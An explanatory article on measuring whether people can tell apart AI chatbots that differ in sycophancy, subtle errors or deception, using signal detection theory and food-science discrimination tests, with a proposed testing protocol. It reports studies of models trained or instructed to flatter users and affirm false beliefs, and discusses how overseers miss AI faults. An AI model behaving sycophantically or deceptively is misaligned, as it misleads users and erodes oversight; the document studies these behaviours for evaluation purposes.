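# How well users can tell apart AI models that differ in subtle misbehaviour

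## What does it mean to tell two models apart?

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Companies often retrain and replace their models, and people switch between them, usually after trying one for a while and finding that it seems fine. Two models can seem equally fine even though one agrees more readily with the user's mistakes, slips more errors into its work, or misleads the user. Food companies and psychologists had methods for testing whether people notice this kind of difference long before chatbots existed, and the same methods can be used to compare models.

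Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, built pairs of models that illustrate the problem. They trained a copy of each of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 3,700 chatbot replies reworded to sound warmer, with the facts meant to stay the same. The warm copies refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, though the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. On plain factual questions, their error rate was about 7 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11 points when the researchers added a false belief to the question, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. In the paper's illustration, a user feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the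 belief, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Would a person who used both versions for a week notice? That depends on what "notice" means.

### Four abilities

Telling two models apart can mean at least four things: noticing that they differ, identifying which one misbehaves, naming the fault, or preferring one to the other. Anyone who reports that users "can't tell" has usually measured only one of these, and a result on one is a poor guide to the others.

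Two models are often easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the misbehaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed that human raters found the warm models' replies warmer than the originals'. The replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. Someone could sort replies by tone and length without learning which model endorses more falsehoods. They might even pick the more accurate model as the worse one, since a blunt correction can feel like worse service.

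People also sometimes pick out the misbehaving model while believing they see no difference. Suppose a user insists that two chatbots are the same, and a tester repeatedly makes the user choose the more flattering one anyway. If the user is right 60 times in 100, where guessing would give about 50, and the pattern holds over more trials, then the user is detecting a difference in the replies that is too faint for them to report or describe.

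Naming a fault is also different from telling two models apart. The original models in the Oxford experiment endorsed false beliefs too, only less often. A user who catches a chatbot agreeing that London is the capital of France can describe the error, but can't tell from that one reply whether the other version makes it less often.

Preference is the loosest of the four. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants in a 2026 study in the journal *Science* preferred sycophantic models to more candid ones, even when the sycophantic ones gave them bad advice. They may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it, or they may have mistaken it for good judgment. Users can also have no preference between models that do differ. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two chatbots that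 differed in how they treated the user's misconceptions. The students rated both equally and 71% noticed no difference, although they did worse work with the sycophantic one.

### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not support it. Researchers define it differently. Bo and colleagues studied only agreement, not praise. Their simplest example is a model that accepts "18 - 12 = 5" because the user said so.

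A subtle error is a mistake that a reader will probably miss without checking, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible paragraph or a line of code that fails only on unusual input. It can be unrelated to what the user believes or wants to hear.

Here, deception means that a model's output leads the user towards a false belief even though the model has information that contradicts it. The output can do this by leaving something out or by stating a falsehood.

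The same sentence can be sycophancy, error or deception. For example, a model might tell a user that their spreadsheet formula is correct when it isn't. If the model would have found the mistake had the user sounded less confident, this is sycophancy. If it would have missed the mistake anyway, it is an error. If its reasoning shows that it found the mistake but said otherwise, it is deception. Telling these apart requires a comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each model the same questions with and without the user's false belief, so they could attribute some of the wrong answers to that belief. An ordinary user asks once and sees only one reply, so they can't make this comparison.

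### Signal detection theory

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces psychologists' theory of judgments made on uncertain evidence to Gustav Fechner, who in the nineteenth century thought about how people compare weights by hand. Someone who lifts 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other will usually find the first heavier, but sometimes the lighter weight feels heavier. Fechner's explanation was that the nervous system adds noise to every sensation, so the person really does feel the difference that way and isn't guessing at random. The more often people confuse two weights, then, the closer together the weights must be in their perception.

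The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who reads a model's answers one at a time and flags those that seem wrong. Every answer seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Faulty answers seem more wrong on average, but the impression varies a lot from answer to answer. A sound answer can look suspicious because the truth is surprising, and a faulty one can read very smoothly. A graph of these impressions would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for sound answers and one for faulty answers.

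Because the curves overlap, no rule for flagging gets everything right. The reviewer has to settle on some strength of impression and flag whatever exceeds it. That cut-off is the criterion. A faulty answer above it is a hit and a faulty answer below it is a miss. A sound answer above it is a false alarm, and a sound answer below it is a correct rejection. Two rates contain all the information, since misses are simply the faulty answers that the reviewer did not flag, and likewise for correct rejections:

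d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell faulty answers from sound ones. When it is 1, a reviewer who favours neither verdict classifies about 69% of answers correctly, and when it is 2, about 84%. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for a reviewer reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags freely. Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same width, but Wixted notes that in real data they often do not.

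Suppose one reviewer flags 40% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.03 and c is 0.77. A second reviewer flags 70% of faulty answers and 31% of sound ones. The z-values are 0.52 and −0.50, so d′ is 1.02 and c is almost 0.

| | Reluctant reviewer | Neutral reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.02 |
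| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are faulty | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy if a tenth are faulty | 85% | 69% |
| Flags per 100 answers if a tenth are faulty | 13 | 35 |

The two reviewers are equally good at telling faults from non-faults. The neutral reviewer catches nearly twice as many faults because that reviewer needs less evidence before reporting one.

A reviewer who never flags a sound answer has a false alarm rate of 0, for which z has no finite value. This often happens when a test has few items. Wixted describes the usual fix, which is to count half a false alarm instead of none, so a reviewer with no false alarms in 25 sound answers gets a rate of 0.02.

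### Why accuracy and complaints mislead

The lower half of the table shows that accuracy depends on the mix of answers as well as on the reviewer. With equal numbers of faulty and sound answers, the neutral reviewer is ahead, 70% to 65%. With one faulty answer in ten, a more realistic mix for a good model, the reluctant reviewer is ahead by 16 points, though neither reviewer has changed. Someone who flagged nothing would beat both, at 90%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' recommendations, makes the related point that a checker's accuracy can change because it detects faults better or because it flags answers more readily, and a single accuracy score cannot separate the two.

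A fair test of whether people can spot faulty answers must also include sound answers and count how many of those the reviewer flags. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect score. Wixted imagines a memory test in which every face appeared earlier. A participant with total amnesia could score 100% on it by answering "yes" every time.

Complaint counts, which are what companies mostly have, are worse for telling models apart. Suppose that model A gives faulty answers 5% of the time and model B 15%. The reluctant reviewer will flag 11 or 12 of every hundred answers from A and 14 or 15 from B. Most of the flags fall on sound answers in both cases, which hides much of the threefold difference in faults. A reviewer whose d′ for faulty answers is 1 has a d′ of only about 0.1 for telling these two models apart from a single answer, because B's extra faults affect only one answer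 in ten.

The model with more faults can even receive fewer complaints. Suppose B, which has three times as many faults as A, is also friendlier, and its tone puts people off complaining. If reviewers apply the neutral criterion to A and the reluctant one to B, they raise 33 flags per hundred answers for A and fewer than 15 for B, even though their ability to see faults hasn't dropped.

There is direct evidence that the way an AI system presents its output can shift the criterion without significantly changing accuracy or sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but in all three groups that received the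 AI's recommendations, people needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. People who explored the evidence with AI support but no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. These were lay people doing puzzles, so extending the result to real experts is a guess, though a reasonable one. A hit also meant finding a theme, not a fault, so the experiment does not show that friendly chatbots make people complain less.

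A reluctant criterion is not necessarily a failing, either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task, gives the standard formula for the best cut-off. The reviewer should flag an answer when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty answer as from a sound one, where

β = (share of sound answers ÷ share of faulty answers) × (stakes of judging a sound answer correctly ÷ stakes of judging a faulty answer correctly)

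The stakes are the benefit of a correct call plus the harm of a wrong one. If one answer in ten is faulty and the stakes are the same for faulty and sound answers, β is 9. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1, that gives a criterion of about 2.2, at which the reviewer catches fewer than 5% of the faults and flags almost no sound answers. So a sensible person who can see faults moderately well will hardly ever report one if faults are rare and missing one is no worse than complaining needlessly. If the stakes are nine times as high for faulty answers, β falls to 1, the criterion falls to 0, and the same person catches 69% of the faults.

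### Human oversight as a detection task

Much AI regulation relies on people to notice when AI systems go wrong. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight can be effective only if the overseers reliably detect errors, a term they use for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They propose a framework for studying this detection, based on signal detection theory. In the framework, features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity, response bias (their name for what the criterion captures), or both.

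The distinction between seeing faults and reporting them matters for improving oversight. An overseer who has trouble seeing faults needs better evidence, more time or more knowledge of the subject, and telling them to be more vigilant will mostly produce false alarms. An overseer who sees faults well but doesn't report them may have a manager who dislikes delays, and training in how to spot errors won't help with that.

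Inaccuracy is easier to judge than unfairness because there is a right answer to compare with. Langer and colleagues point out that to judge unfairness, somebody first has to choose a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) retells their hiring example, in which the provider of a system that selects job candidates promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The overseer finds that the system picked 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, so the output fails the provider's standard. With ten applicants of each sex, however, the system picked three women and four men, and the overseer may conclude that the selection was fair. The overseer has perceived the evidence correctly, so whether this counts as a miss depends on whose standard applies. Laux and Ruschemeier show that the provider, the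 employer and the courts may each use a different one.

Sycophancy has the same difficulty. People will disagree about how much praise a mediocre poem deserves, or how gently a chatbot should treat someone who is grieving. If testers mark replies as "too flattering" by a standard the judges don't share, the judges will have a low d′ even when they notice all the flattery. Experiments on sycophancy are therefore easiest to interpret when the user makes a plain factual mistake, because people agree on what the right answer is, but such experiments leave out much of what people use chatbots for.

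*Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers from In-Mind, reports that people have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI systems become more advanced. Its example is a medical AI that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%, which raises the question of how often the doctors will know when to overrule it. Part of the trouble may be sensitivity, since a better system's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. The criterion may also contribute, since by the formula for β, overseers should become more reluctant to report a fault as faults become rarer.

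### When no one notices

If a company replaces one model with another and hears nothing from its users, the two models may still differ. Users may have seen something odd and not thought it worth reporting, never used the models side by side, or not yet run into the difference. With the 11-point gap that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, if a user states a false belief in one conversation out of ten, the worse model produces one additional wrong endorsement in about 90 conversations. A reviewer like the reluctant one above is 30 points more likely to flag a faulty answer than a sound one, so the change of model leads to one additional flag in about 300 conversations. Few people would notice that from their own use, and a company would need careful records to find it.

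A formal experiment can fail in the same way. If a test finds no significant difference, there may be no difference, or the test may have been too small to find one. To support a claim that two models are equivalent, the testers have to decide in advance on the largest difference they are willing to ignore, then gather enough data to rule out anything larger.

Even if a very large experiment put people's d′ at zero, it would show only that people can't tell the models apart, and the models could still behave differently. The students who used Bo and colleagues' two chatbots mostly saw no difference, but their work was worse with one of them. The 11-point gap came from scoring responses to factual questions with known answers, so it doesn't depend on whether users notice a difference.

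## How would a fair test of this be set up?

Whenever food companies change a recipe or a supplier, they need to know whether people can tell the difference. Their testers hide which product is which and give each judge a task with a right answer, because if they just asked customers whether they noticed a change, the answers would also depend on how sure each person has to be before saying yes. If the panel is right more often than guessing would explain, its members perceive a difference. Audio engineers test recordings and equipment in the same way.

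### Five test designs

Suppose A is the current version of a chatbot and B is a new version that may be more sycophantic. Testers could compare them in any of these ways:

| Test | What the judge sees | What the judge answers | Guessing rate | Must the judge know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) | One reply from A and one from B | Which is more flattering? | 50% | Yes |
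| Triangle | Two replies from one model and one from the other | Which is the odd one out? | 33% | No |
| Duo-trio | A reference reply from one model, then one unlabelled reply from each | Which matches the reference? | 50% | No |
| ABX | A reply labelled A, a reply labelled B, and an unlabelled reply X | Does X come from A or B? | 50% | No |
| Same-different | Two replies, from one model or from both | Same model or different models? | 50% if half the pairs match | No |

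The triangle test has an international standard, ISO 4120. ABX is best known from work on sound. In the experiment behind *Perceptimatic* (2020), a speech perception dataset, listeners heard three speech sounds in a row and said whether the third was more like the first or the second.

Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls 2-AFC a directional test because the tester has to tell judges what kind of difference to look for. The triangle and duo-trio tests are not directional, so judges may use any difference they perceive. These tests are good for finding out whether people can tell two models apart at all. They are a poor way to test whether people notice misbehaviour, because judges could answer every triangle test correctly just by noticing that one model uses more exclamation marks.

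In the same-different test, the answers also depend on how large a difference each judge needs before saying "different". A high share of "different" answers for A–B pairs therefore means little until the testers know how often the same judges say "different" about two replies from A. In the other four tests, the judge has to choose one of the samples or labels, and being cautious doesn't make any particular choice more likely. Judges who habitually pick the reply on the left can still distort the results, so testers shuffle the positions.

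### From share correct to d′

A score of 60% is modest in a 2-AFC test and very good in a triangle test. To put the tests on one scale, food scientists convert scores to d′ with Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published the underlying theory in 1927. The two bell curves now show the impressions that A's and B's replies make on the judge, such as how flattering they seem, and d′ is again the distance between the peaks. Each model adds a rule for how the judge turns these impressions into an answer.

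In 2-AFC the judge simply picks the reply that seems more flattering. Both impressions vary, so their difference varies √2 times as much as either one, and

share correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. When d′ is 1, this is Φ(0.71), or 76%, the figure that Castura, King and Findlay (2018), in *Advances in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, also give.

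In a duo-trio test, the judge picks the reply that seems closer to the reference. If the reference comes from A, B's reply should seem more flattering than A's, and the reference should seem less flattering than the average of the two replies. The judge is right when both conditions hold and also, by luck, when neither does. When d′ is 1, the first condition holds with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 76%, and the second with probability Φ(d′/√6), or 66%, so the share correct is 0.76 × 0.66 + 0.24 × 0.34, or 58%. The same calculation applies to ABX if the judge picks the labelled reply that seems closer to X.

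In the triangle test, the judge reads three replies, finds the two that seem most alike and names the third. Christensen's formula for the chance of a correct answer is an integral that needs a computer, and it gives 42% when d′ is 1.

| d′ | 2-AFC | Duo-trio | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 75% | 60% |

The lower guessing rate explains only part of the triangle test's low scores. Suppose a judge reads two replies from A, which seem 0.2 and 1.3 units flattering, and one from B, which seems 1.7. If asked for the most flattering reply, the judge correctly picks B's. If asked for the odd one out, the judge wrongly picks the reply at 0.2, because 1.3 and 1.7 are close together. The judge has the same impressions both times but uses them less well when looking for the odd one out. With three replies and a d′ of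 1, judges who look for the most flattering reply are right 63% of the time, against 42% for judges who look for the odd one out.

This matters most for subtle differences. When d′ falls from 1 to 0.5, the 2-AFC score drops from 26 points above guessing to 14. The duo-trio and triangle scores drop from about 8 points above guessing to about 2, which a small panel has almost no chance of detecting. In food science, *Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods* lists low power as a weakness of both tests. A panel that fails a triangle test may still be able to pick out the more flattering model when asked to.

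The conversion assumes that judges rely on the same kind of impression in every test, but with chatbots they often won't. If B is much chattier than A and slightly more sycophantic, a triangle test could produce a larger d′ than a 2-AFC test about flattery, because the triangle judges can use the chattiness to tell the models apart.

### The guessing model

There is a simpler way to read a score, which divides the panel into people who always perceive the difference and people who always guess:

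share who truly discriminate = (share correct − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

If 60% of a panel get a triangle test right, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 40% who can tell the samples apart. This result is easy to explain to a manager, but Christensen considers the assumption behind it almost always unreasonable, since most people notice a faint difference on some trials and miss it on others.

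The estimated share of discriminators also depends on the test. For a panel with a d′ of 1, the formula gives 52% in 2-AFC, 16% in duo-trio and 13% in the triangle test, even though the panel is equally sensitive in all three. A company that wanted to report that few users can tell its new model from the old one could get a lower figure by choosing the triangle test.

### What researchers have run so far

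No published study appears to have run a triangle or ABX test between two language models with human judges. Some research on language models uses the name ABX for an automated test. In *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025), for example, a program checks whether a model's internal representation of X is closer to that of A or B. Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six common methods of human evaluation, including quality ratings, choosing the best and worst text, and written feedback. These methods can rank models by quality, but they don't establish whether people can tell the models apart.

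The nearest experiment is in *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024). Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in language technology read a set of texts and tried to identify which of three language models, or human writers, had produced each one. After studying five examples, they were right 21% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%. The task was hard because they had to learn each source's style from one or two texts and recognise it from memory. A judge in a triangle test sees all the samples at once and doesn't need to know anything about the models. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the same people would have noticed a difference side by side. The models, such as ChatGPT in its GPT-3.5 version, are also very old now.

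Researchers have also used signal detection theory to compare AI with humans. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of counselling sessions and marked each therapist as human or AI. They marked 51% of the human therapists as AI, compared with 57% and 60% for two Google models. The paper calls the models almost indistinguishable from humans because d′ was below 1. That cut-off is too high, since a d′ just under 1 means answering correctly about three times in four in a 2-AFC test. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025), a guide for food scientists, describes values between 0.5 and 1 as a slight but perceptible difference. The conclusion still looks right, because the percentages imply a d′ of only about 0.15 to 0.25.

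### Replies that vary

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two of its replies to the same prompt can differ in length, in their examples and even in whether they correct the user's mistake.

Variation between replies from the same model can produce a false positive in a triangle test. Suppose a tester shows 40 judges the same three replies to one question. One reply is much shorter than the others, and all 40 judges pick it. If the short reply came from B, the score is 40 out of 40, but the judges would probably have picked it just as often if all three replies had come from A and the tester had labelled the short one B. The result shows only that those three texts differ. In *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, published by ESN, a network of sensory-research institutes, the food scientist Fiorella Sinesio warns that triangle tests on variable products often give false significant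 results for this kind of reason. Using new replies and new prompts on every trial removes most of the problem.

Food scientists devised another test, the degree-of-difference test, for products that vary from sample to sample, such as pizza and sausages. Judges rate how different two samples are, from "not at all" to "extremely". Some pairs contain the test product and the control, and others contain the control twice. Testers check whether judges rate the mixed pairs as more different than the control pairs. If judges compared AI models this way and gave pairs of outputs from models A and B an average of 4.5 out of 10, and pairs from A alone 4.2, nearly all the difference they perceived would come from the ordinary variation in A's outputs.

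The original degree-of-difference test, from 1985, compares the test product with only one batch of the control. Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006) point out in *Degree of difference testing* that this can miss a product outside the control's normal range, depending on which batch the testers chose. They instead compare the product with two control batches, and those batches with each other. ESN also describes a fuller layout with two batches of each product, which gives six pairs. This layout suits chatbots well because B may be more erratic than A as well as different from it, and the B–B pairs will show that.

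Same-model controls would also help people interpret public rankings. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that two identical copies of a small model, submitted without telling the site, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap could have been due to chance, but someone reading only the ranking would have concluded that one copy was better.

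### Prompts and length of exposure

Most everyday prompts give a chatbot no opportunity to be sycophantic. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends varied, open-ended prompts for predicting behaviour in real use, and a curated set for ranking models on a small budget. Lee found that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type what they like, as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions. Lee also argues that curated questions produce larger gaps between models, but the evidence is mixed. Among the pairs of models with the most votes, the typical gap was slightly smaller on MT-Bench.

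Curated prompts are useful for testing sycophancy regardless of those figures. Prompts in which the user states a false belief show the panel the relevant behaviour far more often than normal use would. The testers also need some prompts in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everybody would look like the honest one.

*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) proposes picking the prompts on which two models' replies differ most, so that judges don't waste time on ties. This works for finding a difference, but it exaggerates how easily users would notice one, so results from such prompts shouldn't go into an estimate of what people notice in ordinary use.

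Even with good prompts, one reply from each model is rarely enough to tell them apart. Suppose B endorses users' false beliefs 11 percentage points more often than A, as the warm models did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. On most questions, both models will correct the user or both will agree with the user. A judge who noticed every endorsement, and guessed when the replies didn't differ in this respect, would pick the more sycophantic model only 55.5% of the time (50% plus half of the 11-point gap). If A endorses 10% of false beliefs and B 21%, and the judge sees replies to ten questions from each, the figure rises to 75%. A judge may therefore score poorly on single replies because they contain too little evidence. Longer exposure gives people more evidence, although they also get tired and forget what they read.

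### Transcripts or live conversation

With fixed transcripts, every judge can see the same material, and the testers can check each reply in advance. In a live conversation, the judge can follow up on replies and ask questions meant to catch the model misbehaving.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it may matter whether participants question a model themselves or only read transcripts, though its task was telling humans from AI. The study used 500 transcripts of people questioning an unseen partner to decide whether it was human. The questioners were right 64.8% of the time, while 109 students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. The questioners came from social media and the readers from a university's psychology department, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the two groups.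 But the readers did about as well as the questioners at recognising humans and a very simple 1960s chatbot, and did worse only with the GPT models, which suggests that the lack of interaction made a difference.

The readers were less accurate with longer transcripts. Questioners could end a conversation early, and probably did when a partner revealed what it was, so the short transcripts may have contained the best clues. Testers comparing chatbots can avoid this problem by fixing the number of turns in advance.

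Sycophancy is a further reason to test users with both transcripts and live conversations. Flattery may be easier to recognise in a transcript, where it is aimed at someone else. In a live conversation, however, the model has no false claim to agree with unless the user makes one. Live testers can deal with this by assigning topics on which people are often mistaken and by sending each message to both models at once.

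### Hiding the models' identity

A fair test would hide the models' names, because judges who know which model they are reading may answer from its reputation. It would also need to limit differences in length and formatting that could identify the model. In August 2025 an anonymous developer built a website where people could choose between unnamed replies from OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, the developer made both models give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to see which was which. The site recorded preferences, so its results don't show how well people would have told the models apart.

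An AI model can tell which company's model wrote a text from the wording alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 single texts with no names attached. It named the right company for 98% of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. People may miss many of the cues it used, and two versions from one company should be harder to tell apart, but heavy users of a chatbot may well recognise its habits.

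Testers can remove headings, bullet points and emoji, and ask both models for replies of similar length. They can also leave the replies alone and adjust for these features afterwards. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena's "style control" does this by including length and formatting in the statistical model of the votes. Tone is harder to control. A warm reply that avoids correcting the user is sycophantic partly because of its wording, so rewriting it in a neutral tone could remove the sycophancy being tested. The best compromise is probably to remove the formatting, keep the wording, and run a second version of the test with unedited replies, since those are what users see.

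### Telling judges what to look for

Panelists who know the test is about sycophancy will look for it, which most users don't do. Their score measures what people can detect when alerted, while an uninformed panel's score is closer to what people notice unprompted. Testers need both scores, and should use different people for each or run the uninformed test first, because panelists can't forget the test's purpose once they know it.

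Informed judges also need a definition of the misbehaviour. If they are asked "Which reply is more sycophantic?", each judge may apply a different standard. Testers can check the answer to a more specific question, such as "Which assistant agrees more readily when the user is wrong?"

### A protocol for two versions of an assistant

The following steps combine these methods for a company that suspects its new version, B, of being more sycophantic than the current one, A.

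1. Before collecting any data, write down the main comparison, the number of judges and the equivalence margin.
2. Write a set of factual questions with settled answers. In one form of each question the user states a false belief, and in another the user states the correct one. Add a separate set of ordinary requests that resembles what customers send.
3. Collect two replies to every prompt from each version, using the settings that customers get. Call the four sets A1, A2, B1 and B2.
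4. Check the replies against the answer key and count how often each version endorses a false belief. If the rates are the same, the panel can't detect a difference in this kind of sycophancy, and any difference it does find has another source.
5. Remove names and formatting, record the length of each reply, and leave the wording alone.
6. Put the replies into bundles of about ten, so that a judge compares two bundles that answer the same ten prompts. Make all six pairings: A1–A2, B1–B2 and the four that mix A with B. Shuffle the prompts, the pairings and the left-right positions separately for each judge.
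7. Ask a panel of ordinary users, who don't know the purpose, to rate from 0 to 10 how different the two bundles are. Then ask them to describe any difference in their own words, which shows whether they can name the fault.
8. Give a second panel the definition and a few practice examples with answers. Show these judges the mixed pairs from the factual questions and ask which assistant agrees more readily when the user is wrong. Slip in some same-version pairs to find out whether judges favour one side of the screen.
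9. Have a third panel chat with both versions side by side for a fixed number of turns on assigned topics, and ask the same question at the end.
10. For the uninformed panel, subtract the average rating of the same-version pairs from the average rating of the mixed pairs. For the informed and live panels, convert the share correct to d′ by multiplying z(share correct) by √2, so that 64% correct gives a d′ of 0.5. Score the informed panel a second time on only those pairs in which one bundle really does contain more endorsements, to separate judges who missed the sycophancy from judges who had none to see.
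11. Allow for the fact that answers from one judge, or about one prompt, tend to resemble each other. *Individual differences in replicated multi-product experiments with Thurstonian mixed models* describes a way to do this for judges who make repeated paired comparisons, and testers can treat prompts similarly. An analysis that counts 20 answers from one person as 20 people will find differences that aren't there.

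If the informed panel does well and the uninformed panel rates mixed and same-version pairs alike, customers could probably recognise the sycophancy if someone pointed it out, but the company shouldn't expect them to report it. If the uninformed panel sees a clear difference and calls the sycophantic version "friendlier", customers will notice the change and may well welcome it.

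## Do people notice when one chatbot is more sycophantic?

None of the main experiments on sycophancy used every control in that protocol, but several recorded what people noticed. Their results seem to conflict. Most students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues missed the sycophancy, while readers in a later study noticed it easily. The two groups had very different tasks, which explains much of the conflict.

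### The debugging experiment

Bo and colleagues gave their 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The students were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using the sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other, in varying order. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

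The researchers wanted the chatbots to behave differently only when a student was mistaken, so they first sent each question to a separate language model that had the solutions. This model listed what the student seemed to believe and which of those beliefs were wrong, and both chatbots received the list. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which corrected people's mistakes when given the list, so the less sycophantic chatbot needed no further instructions. The researchers instructed the sycophantic one to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, and never to hint at a better answer. If a student asked for help with an irrelevant fix, the less sycophantic chatbot would steer them towards the real problem, while the sycophantic one would write the code they asked for.

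The students improved the faulty program by 49% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and by 5% with the sycophantic one, on a scale where 0% is the faulty program's score and 100% is the score with every planted error fixed.

In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Twelve said they had noticed none. Five mentioned something other than sycophancy, such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. Seven described the sycophancy, saying for example that one chatbot agreed more or offered fewer alternative ideas. The 71% who failed to notice sycophancy therefore include five students who noticed a different contrast between the chatbots.

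Many students noticed that the chatbots responded differently but attributed this to their own prompting. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were irrelevant or uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. These explanations were partly right, because the sycophantic chatbot gave bad answers only when the question wasn't reasonable, and this probably made the sycophancy harder to see. The students couldn't see that the other chatbot would have corrected the mistake in the same question. They would have had to try one mistaken idea on both chatbots to find out, but they had a different program to repair each time.

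### What the interviews can and cannot show

Seven students described the sycophancy without any hint. The interviews can't show how many of the others could detect it, because people can perceive a difference without reporting it. Many students first said they had noticed nothing, then listed differences when pressed, though they felt they had too little evidence to be sure. In signal detection terms, these students had a cautious criterion for reporting a difference, so their first answers reveal little about their sensitivity to it.

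Estimating d′ also requires a false alarm rate, which the researchers couldn't measure because no students used the same chatbot twice. If 5% of students given two identical chatbots would have called one more agreeable, then with a hit rate of 29%, d′ would be about 1.1. If 20% would have done so, d′ would be only 0.3. Requiring every student to choose the more agreeable chatbot would have avoided most of this uncertainty.

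The sample was also small, so seven out of 24 people noticing is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 49%. The researchers found that neither knowledge of machine learning nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who noticed, but with only seven people noticing, they could have missed a strong relationship.

Bo and colleagues mention two limitations. Most students asked each chatbot only two to ten questions, so more people might notice the difference over weeks of use. But the experiment probably exaggerated the difference between the chatbots. The list of mistakes made the less sycophantic chatbot more corrective than an ordinary one, and the researchers encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with.

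### When agreement seems objective

People usually talk to one chatbot at a time, so they have to recognise sycophancy without a second chatbot to compare it with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint that later appeared in *Science*. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version, instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated their own behaviour about one point closer to "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did.

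The researchers also asked participants to write down their impressions, and used GPT-4o to find those that described the chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased. These made up 7% of the impressions of sycophantic chatbots and 8% of the impressions of the others, which is not a significant difference. Some people praised the sycophantic version's guidance as "free from bias".

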